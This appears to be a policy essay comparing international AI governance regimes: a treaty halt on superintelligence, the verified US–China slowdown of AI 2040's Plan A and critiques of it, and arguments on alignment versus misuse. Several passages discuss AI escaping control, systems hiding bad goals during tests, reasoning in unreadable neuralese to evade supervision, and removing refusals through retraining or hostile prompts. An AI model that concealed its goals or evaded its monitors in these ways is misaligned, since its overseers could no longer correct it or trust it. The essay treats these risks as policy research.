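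Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations to train. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would need a little over three years, which should give spies a good chance of noticing. Two years of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would cut the time to about four months. With that progress and 100,000 hidden chips, training would take less than two weeks. The treaty's dispute procedure allows five days for an explanation and another day before inspectors get in, not counting the Council's deliberations. A country with better algorithms and many hidden chips might therefore finish before inspectors were allowed in.

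Countries could lengthen breakout time by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the chips are useful for running existing models, and they think monitoring can be good enough. They would let factories keep making AI chips under supervision, with limits on annual production if stocks grew too large. This gives up some safety for political appeal, and a government that didn't trust the inspectors would have good reason to want the chips and factories destroyed.

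They acknowledge these limits, and believe the draft would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today" but that progress in AI could weaken it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeat this in the conference version, which appeared under the same title in July 2026. The original draft relied partly on an August 2025 judgement that existing models did not clearly seem able to advance AI research very much. If newer models can, inspectors will have to monitor what people use models for as well as what they train, and Scher and colleagues say monitoring use is much harder. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need stricter controls than the one they drafted.

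They also use this argument against pausing later. Delay leaves more chips to find and more time to build secret data centres. Developers may also train a model that is dangerous to run, and a ban on training would then come too late.

### Whether enforcement by force fits a low risk of war

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. In an emergency, a member could skip the milder steps.

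Any member could take such action on credible evidence, without asking the Council first. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to publish its reasons, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the threat had gone. The draft forbids using an action as a pretext for annexation or regime change. Members would also agree not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions. The Council would review each case afterwards. Because it works by consensus, the United States and China could probably each block a finding against themselves.

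The treaty resembles threatened sabotage, which Barnett and Scher rated as high risk for war, but its members agree in advance on what is forbidden, inspectors can clear up false alarms, and no member has to race for fear that another is secretly ahead. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avoid military conflict, arguing that countries frightened of superintelligence might attack one another even without a treaty and would benefit from having alternatives.

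That is persuasive if both leading powers want to keep the treaty. They could stop most smaller countries by denying them chips, and an attack on a small country's data centre, though illegal or unjust in some cases, would be unlikely to start a great-power war. The danger comes if one of the two leading powers cheats or leaves. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite, the Stuxnet cyberattack and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, were both against Iran, which is a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond. A promise not to retaliate would also mean little to a power that had already decided to break the treaty.

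Leaving the treaty would be especially tense. A country must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during that time. After it leaves, other members may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. No great power has accepted withdrawal terms like these, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the terms go beyond the precedents they could readily find. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. As a stronger guarantee, the two leading powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, but the draft does not require this.

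The low rating for war therefore assumes that the United States and China both keep supporting the halt. If one of them turned against it, the risk of war would be closer to the risk under threatened sabotage. A mid rating would allow for this possibility. Using the same invented numbers as before, it would lower the halt's chance of avoiding all four catastrophes from 85 to 78 per cent.

### Whether two governments would have too much power

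A body that can inspect data centres, approve training and track researchers could help a government entrench itself. Barnett and Scher say centralised control of compute creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. This helps explain why lock-in is the only catastrophe for which they rate the halt as mid. They hope to reduce the risk with a multilateral treaty that imposes the same duties on everyone.

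The draft treaty gives its members roughly equal duties but unequal powers. The United States and China can rewrite the treaty for all members, decide who joins them on the Council and withhold AI chips from any country that refuses to sign. The veto protects each of them from the other, but it doesn't protect a country that both want to restrain, or an American or Chinese researcher whose own government uses the treaty as an excuse to watch critics.

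Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is much worse. They expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed anyone, they think perhaps one to ten people would control it. Under a halt, nobody would have such a system. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. They suggest limiting new powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries. Governments would not need to own the chips, and inspectors could share only information relevant to the treaty.

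The proponents' strongest argument is that if development stops before AI systems can replace soldiers and officials, a ruler still needs people who can refuse orders. A halt would therefore block the most worrying path to permanent tyranny, although governments could still use existing models for surveillance. But the safeguards inside each country are much vaguer than the rules for chips, and a treaty meant to last for decades gives officials a long time to find other uses for their powers. A mid rating for lock-in seems fair. Even if lock-in were rated high and war mid, the halt would avoid all four catastrophes about 61 per cent of the time on the invented numbers, compared with 56 per cent for sabotage.

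### Loss of control and misuse under a halt

The rating for loss of control is low because, if the treaty works, nobody trains the systems that could take over. The restrictions cover more than today's methods because Scher and colleagues worry that a different approach to AI might need far less computation, in which case counting chips would offer little protection.

The low rating for misuse is more doubtful. A halt would stop developers from releasing more capable open-weight models, but people could keep those they have already downloaded and retrain them to help with weapons, using too few operations to need approval. The draft also encourages specialised AI for fields such as drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues reported that many of the best biological tools could be misused and that few had any safeguards. The Technical Body could test specialised models in the monitored band for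 dangerous abilities, but a biological model trained with fewer than 10²² operations would fall below that band. The low rating would be justified only if governments had separate controls on such tools and on laboratory supplies.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Existing models and specialised research would preserve some of the benefits, but not the discoveries that a much more capable general system might have made possible. For someone with an incurable disease, a delay of several decades would mean never benefiting from those discoveries.

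They justify the halt by arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower probability. A reader who puts the risk at 10 per cent has a strong reason to accept large sacrifices, but the case for a halt lasting decades is much weaker if the risk is one in ten thousand, especially if less drastic measures could reduce it further.

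The restrictions on research are probably the hardest part to defend. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see no other way to prevent superintelligence for long. They list American precedents, including a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and the rules that restricted private use of encryption until 1996. Kapoor and Narayanan treat the encryption rules as a warning against such controls.

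The precedents show that governments can restrict knowledge, but not that they do it wisely. Whether American courts would allow such restrictions is also unsettled. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the secrecy law. Scher and colleagues would offer affected researchers incentives, following a programme that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But they also consider severe punishment, and suggest that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A ban on publishing or teaching certain ideas would be hard to keep narrow, since a method that makes training cheaper for a hospital may do the same for a secret laboratory.

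Scher and colleagues have a fair answer, for now, to Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that AI has no physical bottleneck. TSMC alone makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. But this bottleneck lasts only while dangerous AI needs large numbers of advanced chips, so the treaty's restrictions on chips depend on its more controversial restrictions on ideas.

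### How a halt could end

A halt would provide more time, but Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They would lift it once people had justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. They think reaching that confidence could take decades, or even centuries, and say the field lacks even a theoretical plan for doing so.

Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions:

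- a strong alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years
- established agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence
- good controls on misuse and proliferation
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop the technology

The treaty has unlimited duration and contains none of these conditions. The two leading powers would have to agree to lift the restrictions, so the one that expected to gain less from renewed development could keep them in place.

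It may also be hard to show that an alignment method works without testing it on a system powerful enough to be dangerous, because small models might never display the problems that matter. The draft's exceptions for safety work could help, and Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of a secure international project, similar to the physics laboratory CERN, that would continue cautiously while everyone else stopped. But this project would have the most capable AI, so its members would face the same questions about control and abuse of power as a national project.

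Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but they prefer an agreement that can last much longer, since leaders could still end it early. Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems could solve the problem quickly. More capable systems might, but they would also be more dangerous, and researchers would need good reason to trust their answers.

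Ending a halt badly could be worse than never starting one. Martin and colleagues warned of a sudden surge in AI after a halt. The draft reduces this danger by restricting research on chips and allowing limits on their production, but it can't remove the pressure on governments that suspect cheating. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandoned it in a panic, they would be racing with little idea of how far ahead their rivals were.

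### Getting governments to agree

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. As of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt frontier development. But MIRI argues that support for a policy can appear suddenly, after a near miss or a surge of public concern, and that governments should have a plan ready.

It also describes a gradual route. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for certain purposes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking their own chips. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Next, they would test inspection methods together and negotiate limits before signing a full agreement and bringing in other countries. The AI talks that the two countries agreed to hold in 2026 could become an early step, but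 neither government has accepted a limit on training.

The gradual route makes failure less harmful, because hotlines and advance warnings are useful even if no halt follows. If they lowered the risk of war under light regulation from mid to low, an attempt at a halt would need about a 30 per cent chance of success to beat sabotage, instead of 35, on the invented numbers. Even 30 per cent would be hard to reach, because the treaty would require two rivals to give up the technology each most fears the other will build.

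## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

A slowdown would require less of the United States and China than a halt would. Both would keep developing AI, but at an agreed pace and with each able to see what the other was doing. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, works out such a deal in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote both.

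The plan, called Plan A, is written as a year-by-year story, with more than a dozen supplements on technical details. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it otherwise would have. The story assumes that the American government chooses wisely throughout, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

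Kokotajlo described the alternatives to Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. Plan D is the default race. Under Plan C the United States spends a few months of its lead on safety, and under Plan B it may also sabotage Chinese AI. Plan S, for shutdown, resembles MIRI's halt. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

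### The steps of the deal

The two governments would start with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan and SMIC's in China, can make them. The governments would order these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check that they complied. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, regards this as a tighter version of existing controls.

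Next, the governments would track down the chips already in use and move them to licensed data centres. Each country could send inspectors to the other's sites and install equipment that shows what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo thinks the first equipment would cost a few billion dollars and add at most 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre.

Data centres that serve customers would keep their users' business private. Those that train models would publish their activity logs, including each model's design and the methods used to align it, for anyone to study. Companies would still keep the trained parameters secret.

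They could then keep improving their models up to a ceiling on capability. The two governments would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate, and people everywhere could use the resulting models. Nobody could let AI systems redesign AI at full speed, because that would set off an intelligence explosion. The governments would also steer companies towards larger training runs and away from new algorithms, because a hidden project can copy an idea much more easily than it can acquire a million chips.

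The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, once AI matched the best human experts in nearly every profession. Companies could still make more copies of the AI, so in the story the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year around 2032, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Governments cap the growth of chips and robots and use the scheme's revenue to pay every citizen a dividend.

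Meanwhile, a vast number of AI systems would study alignment. Around 2040, if people were satisfied with the results, they would give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, leave everyday policy to human politicians, and allow superintelligence. Otherwise, the pause would continue.

### How many chips inspectors would find

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Inspectors would find most of them in large data centres and trace the rest through sales records, as they would under MIRI's draft treaty.

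Ordinary computers matter much less. Kokotajlo thinks only about 1 per cent of the compute useful for AI progress lies outside large data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on scattered devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which is more than any government could use in secret.

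Smuggling is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Many of these chips are probably in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway, but Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where the others are. The government might sincerely want a deal and still be unable to prove that it had no secret project. He would therefore have the United States either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, since badly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

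A verified slowdown also needs monitoring equipment, which Alexander says would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is a little more cautious, and judges that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trusted, where they could check each other's records without exposing secrets. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government and industry jointly build and test such technology, including one fully verifiable data centre. Even a two-year wait could be too long if the decision to slow down came in a crisis, so this work is worth starting before the two countries agree a deal.

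### What a hidden project could do

In one branch of the scenario, the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station. The project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research. According to the scenario's calculations, a project this small would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

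A rough calculation shows why it would take so long. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. That gives

*T* = *T*₀ / *k*^0.7,

where *T*₀ is how long the explosion would take with some reference amount of compute, and *k* is the compute available as a multiple of that amount. Suppose five companies shared the world's research chips equally, and each could complete the explosion in a year. Each would have 40 times as much compute as the hidden project, which would therefore need about 13 years. The authors' own model is more detailed, and published research could help the hidden project go faster, but the answer is of the same order.

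Kokotajlo adds that people who fear hidden projects should fear the present race even more, because if a secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could reach it within months. That is a good argument for slowing the companies down, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be safe from cheating. Under Plan A the large companies stop and wait, so a hidden project only has to finish before the pause ends. On these numbers, a five-year pause seems safe but a 20-year pause does not. This is awkward for Plan A, which would extend the pause for as long as alignment requires. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, and the safety of a longer pause depends on their being right.

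A government that is behind might also cheat just to slow the leader down, with no hope of winning. It could sign the deal, study everything the leader publishes, and then hide chips or object whenever the leader wanted to raise the ceiling. This would work even if its secret project never succeeded, because the leader loses time by keeping its side of the bargain. Estimates of how long a hidden project would take to reach superintelligence therefore don't address this risk. The leader's main protection is that it can also leave the deal, but the consequences of leaving are the plan's greatest weakness.

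### Why a collapse could be worse than no deal

Davidson compares Plan A to people who stop a fire outside their city and then fill the city with buildings made of dry tinder to help them study and guide the fire. The deal holds back software from about 2030 but lets companies keep accumulating chips. If the deal collapsed, the companies could use all those chips for the intelligence explosion it was supposed to prevent.

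| When the deal collapses | Compute, relative to 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

Forbidden algorithms would also accumulate, because companies would have to publish new algorithms even when governments judged them too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the agreement could then adopt them all at once. As more companies and countries caught up with the frontier, more of them would be able to start an intelligence explosion.

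Each government would know this about the others. If one secret project could produce superintelligence within a week, a government that merely suspected its rival of running one might decide to go first. The deal would then be least stable in its final years, when a collapse would do the most harm.

How much this should count against Plan A depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Davidson notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, the deal could supply the missing compute and make the outcome much worse. So the objection should worry people who are moderately concerned about AI more than those who already expect disaster.

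### Mutually assured compute destruction

To address this problem, the AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country could destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal. Each would also store some chips where its rival could not threaten them, in line with what it had before the deal. If the deal collapsed, both sides would be back roughly where they started.

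Kokotajlo would do this in two ways. Engineers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Each government could also build its data centres where the rival could easily seize them, such as Mongolia for American ones and Canada for Chinese ones. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before foreign troops arrived. Firing missiles at a data centre outside Washington could start a world war, while shutting one down in Mongolia might not. If Canada refused to host the data centres, Kokotajlo expects another country would agree in return for money or a share in the AI industry.

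Both sides would consent to this vulnerability in advance and design it to be as bloodless as possible, unlike the sabotage that governments might threaten without an agreement. But it would have to work very quickly. Publishing the logs in real time would help, because rival companies and foreign experts could spot a dangerous experiment as soon as it began, whereas a company could misbehave for weeks between monthly inspections. But a deliberate cheat would try to corrupt the monitoring first, perhaps with the help of millions of expert-level AI systems. A few days' delay in noticing an intelligence explosion would be serious if the explosion took two weeks, and would make the threat useless if it took 14 hours.

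The cheating country might also disable the shutdown codes, send troops to defend its data centres, and copy its models elsewhere before losing the hardware. A third power would complicate matters further. If China alone could reach some European data centres, the United States would have to rely on its main rival to stop a European project.

Davidson's greatest doubt is whether a government would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China would still have a working economy, unlike a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack, and it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed American ones. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States would soon replace what it had lost. By the late 2030s, that could mean destroying most of the physical economy on both sides.

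A government might expect to lose 10 per cent of everything it cares about in the exchange, and all of it if its rival's project goes wrong. If it is sure that destroying the data centres would work, it should do so when it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. A few years later, when AI runs much more of the economy, it might expect to lose 50 per cent in the exchange, and should then act only if it thinks disaster is more likely than not. The threat to destroy the data centres would therefore become less believable as the danger grew.

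Kokotajlo replies that the cost is meant to be high. If it were low, governments might delete each other's chips over a tariff. He accepts that a future American president might restart the race with a plausible argument that it was safe, and that other countries might not stop it for fear of harming their economies. He still thinks the world would be better off than it is now, because people would have had several years to examine the evidence. His conclusion depends on the present race being as dangerous as he believes, so someone who thinks disaster is unlikely without a deal needn't accept it.

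The threat to destroy compute therefore looks fairly credible in the first years of the deal and weak by the end. One remedy Davidson raises is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat credible again, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone had time to correct it.

### Growing through software instead

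Davidson would rather avoid building up so much compute. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If this deal collapsed, there would be no enormous stock of new chips to speed up the race.

The drawback is that changes to algorithms may be more dangerous than larger versions of familiar models. Today's models do much of their long reasoning in written text, which people can check for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in its own internal representations, sometimes called neuralese, might be more efficient but much harder to supervise. With plenty of chips, developers could keep using readable reasoning even if it needed ten times as much compute. Good algorithms are also easier for a hidden project to steal than chips, and they would still be known if the agreement collapsed.

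Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable, and Davidson isn't sure which version is safer. But Davidson makes a strong case for starting with software. Governments could easily permit more data centres later if software proved hard to control, but it would be much harder to persuade them to demolish data centres their economies had come to depend on.

### Plan A against the four criteria

Kokotajlo considers loss of control the gravest danger, and thinks it more likely than not under present race conditions. He relies first on containment, in which AI systems from several companies would monitor one another while teams of humans and AI tried to get past the monitoring. Developers would have time to remove training tasks that reward cheating, and to start again with a different design if a model proved dishonest. He hopes this would produce expert-level systems that were honest in ordinary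 situations, though perhaps not in all. Huge numbers of them could then look for a more reliable solution, perhaps a mathematical proof.

He describes MIRI researchers as expecting the plan to fail before that point, because officials would approve systems that only seemed to be aligned. His own main worry is similar. Regulators with several years and public evidence would probably judge better than companies in a race, but they would still face strong pressure to approve systems. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for detailing how countries would watch and threaten each other but including no decision procedures. In Kokotajlo's account, each country regulates its own companies, and a rival that disagrees can argue, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the compute. That leaves a wide range of cases in which a project is dangerous but nobody is frightened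 enough to stop it.

The plan protects less against misuse, and Kokotajlo admits that this is his least satisfying answer. Terrorists could use the models, but they could not download them and strip out their safeguards. Governments would also invest heavily in defences, though biology would remain the weak point. Publishing everything would make dangerous faults easier to find, but it would also let anyone read the training methods, and a small group might use them to improve an open-weight model already in circulation.

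The plan reduces the danger of war mainly by letting other countries catch up, so that none has to fear being suddenly subjugated. The benefits of the deal would also grow each year, which gives governments a reason to preserve it. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep an advantage in compute. Davidson reports that, in the scenario, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 per cent. If the deal collapsed without anyone destroying the new chips, China would be in a much better position than it is now. He fears this could end in a single global dictator. An American president might refuse to sign because of these figures.

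The plan's main safeguards against lock-in are several competing suppliers of AI and public records of how they train it. A company that gave its models a secret loyalty would have to hide it from experts around the world. Kokotajlo accepts that transparency alone wouldn't stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, and he adds the dividend, honest AI advisers for voters, and limits on AI's use in political persuasion. But 92 per cent of people would have no paid work and so could not strike. The planned transfer of military authority to AI is also a kind of lock-in, which might permanently prevent coups or entrench a mistake that nobody had noticed by 2040.

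Barnett and Scher did not rate this regime, but if both countries keep the deal, a middle rating on each catastrophe seems fair. With the invented numbers, those ratings give a 66 per cent chance of avoiding all four, compared with 85 per cent for a working halt and 56 per cent for sabotage. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15 per cent risk would give Plan A an 85 per cent chance, but it concerns total catastrophe and may leave out wars and epidemics from which people could recover.

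If the fallback is light regulation, an attempt at Plan A would need about a 61 per cent chance of success to be a better choice than sabotage. The estimate of 5 to 20 per cent is for governments adopting something like the plan at all, so a determined attempt might have better odds. But the calculation favours Plan A, because it assumes that a failed deal leaves the world no worse off than before.

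### Going too slowly and going too fast

If the deal is so risky, the obvious response is a slower pace or a complete shutdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the researchers' view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a shutdown and considers it far more reasonable than a race, but he prefers Plan A because he doubts that any agreement would last long enough for a shutdown to succeed.

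The history of arms control gives that doubt some support. Alexander notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. An AI deal with a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year would have about a 60 per cent chance of lasting a decade but only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years.

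Delay postpones medical advances and brings any hidden project closer to success. As chips and algorithms improve, a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous model. People would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. Alexander concludes that the delay should last decades at most.

If developers go too fast, they may not discover their mistake in time, especially if a system hides a bad goal during tests. They may also have to stop and start again several times on the way to superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone, though he thinks a large workforce of trustworthy AI systems might solve alignment in a few years. The plan therefore depends on having trustworthy AI researchers before anyone has worked out how to make AI trustworthy. Early containment is meant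 to solve this problem, but nobody knows whether it would.

His team's modelling suggested a pause of roughly ten years, but he would lengthen it if alignment was going badly and shorten it if the deal was about to collapse. Shortening it safely is hard, because a government that expected its rival to leave the deal soon would be under pressure to declare its own systems safe before then.

Plan A would hardly feel slow to the people living through it. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI development stopped at today's models, they would change society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Under the plan, far more capable AI would take most jobs within a decade. This would give society little time to adjust, so people who want a slowdown mainly for that purpose might prefer a halt.

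### How near the two governments were in late 2026

Kokotajlo doubts that Chinese leaders take loss of control very seriously. He thinks they expect their position to improve with time, and would want a deal only if they came to fear AI itself or realised that they could not catch up. American officials may be quicker to see the danger but less willing to give up a lead.

He now thinks the scenario should have begun with American regulation, because many voters want it whatever China does. One rule he suggests would make companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which may now take about half. Inspectors could check this fairly easily. He guesses the rule would slow progress by a quarter to a half, and that China would slow down too because it copies so much from American companies. The United States could then invite China to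 match the rule. This looks like a better first step than a grand bargain, because it would still be useful if China refused.

Company leaders moved closer to this position in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

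Governments had not gone as far. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Within days, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

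Attitudes could change quickly. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number the American and Chinese players agreed to switch off their data centres. They usually did so too late, after an AI system had escaped control. An incident channel might get the two governments to discuss a shutdown earlier, and it could help them distinguish an accident from an attack. But neither would learn from it where the other's chips are, and Plan A can't begin until both know.

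## Where guarding against one catastrophe raises another

A verified slowdown would make people less likely to lose control of AI, but if the deal broke down, the chips that companies had accumulated in the meantime could make the outcome worse than if there had been no deal. The other regimes have side effects too.

| Regime | Mainly guards against | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | War, since no government openly seeks dominance | Loss of control, since nobody can stop every company at once |
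| Wide release with stronger defences | Lock-in | Misuse until the defences are ready, and loss of control |
| US national project | Misuse | War and lock-in |
| Threatened sabotage | One country's dominance | War |
| Treaty halt | Loss of control | Lock-in, through the powers needed to enforce it, and lost benefits |
| Verified slowdown | Loss of control | War, if the deal collapses late |

Most of these side effects come from the same few conflicts. Philosophers and political scientists have studied these conflicts in general terms, and their work helps show which ones better design could ease.

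### Obedient AI in bad hands

Alignment is the usual remedy for loss of control, but an AI that obeys its user will also obey one who wants to do harm. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask whether successful alignment would itself be dangerous. They consider AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Such an AI may take power from humanity if its goals are wrong, but if it reliably does what its operators want, they gain that power and could use it to subjugate everyone else. Alignment removes an obstacle for a would-be dictator, who can't carry out a long plan with a system that keeps pursuing its own goals.

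They don't think the conflict is inevitable, because much depends on whom the AI is aligned with. If it serves one company or one president, its goals give no weight to anybody else, a problem that wouldn't arise if it served everyone whose interests matter morally.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Worse, a system could be obedient enough to help with one devastating attack and still turn on its operators later. Limited goals may help, since a system that only has to finish a task by tonight has less use for extra power than one that must maximise something forever.

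Another choice is whether an AI's goals should change when its operator's do. An AI with fixed goals is hard to redirect towards a new crime, but it becomes misaligned if people change their minds. An AI that always adopts its operator's latest goals avoids that problem, but it will adopt criminal goals too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then look at the techniques developers use. The most common one trains a system to produce more of the answers that people or another AI model prefer. Developers want the system to be helpful, honest and harmless. But helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a user asks for something dangerous, and attackers write prompts that exploit this. A little further training can also remove the system's refusals while leaving it helpful. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, the version in which an AI model rates the answers, acknowledged that their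 method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

In representation engineering, developers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, and strengthen or weaken them. The same technique can make a model more honest or more deceptive, depending on who uses it.

Anyone who can use a model can try a hostile prompt. Retraining a model requires more access, and changing its internal activity normally requires access to its weights. An open-weight release gives everyone all of these options, while a national project gives them to a few insiders.

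Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential techniques probably raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they call the matter speculative. They see more promise in robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs. Greater robustness makes refusals more reliable without giving anyone a new way to choose the model's goals. But they warn that corrigibility, which lets people correct an AI, also lets people repurpose it.

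Their argument is stronger for tyranny than for terrorism, because a dictator who wants to replace an army needs AI that stays dependable for years, while a terrorist may need only a few correct answers, which a badly aligned model could supply. Giving up on alignment would therefore do little to prevent biological attacks, and much of what they call misuse belongs under lock-in.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, whether or not it escapes control, and that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, only regimes that limit capabilities address the danger. But if somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, alignment research would still be worth doing, because the alternative is to build it without that research.

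### Policing that could outlast its purpose

Keeping dangerous technology from bad users requires somebody with the power to stop them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the general argument for creating that power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

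In his main example, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom regards this as luck. In the imagined case, secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method. Governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and metal. Punishment wouldn't deter people who were ready to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide.

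Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from acting illegally, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

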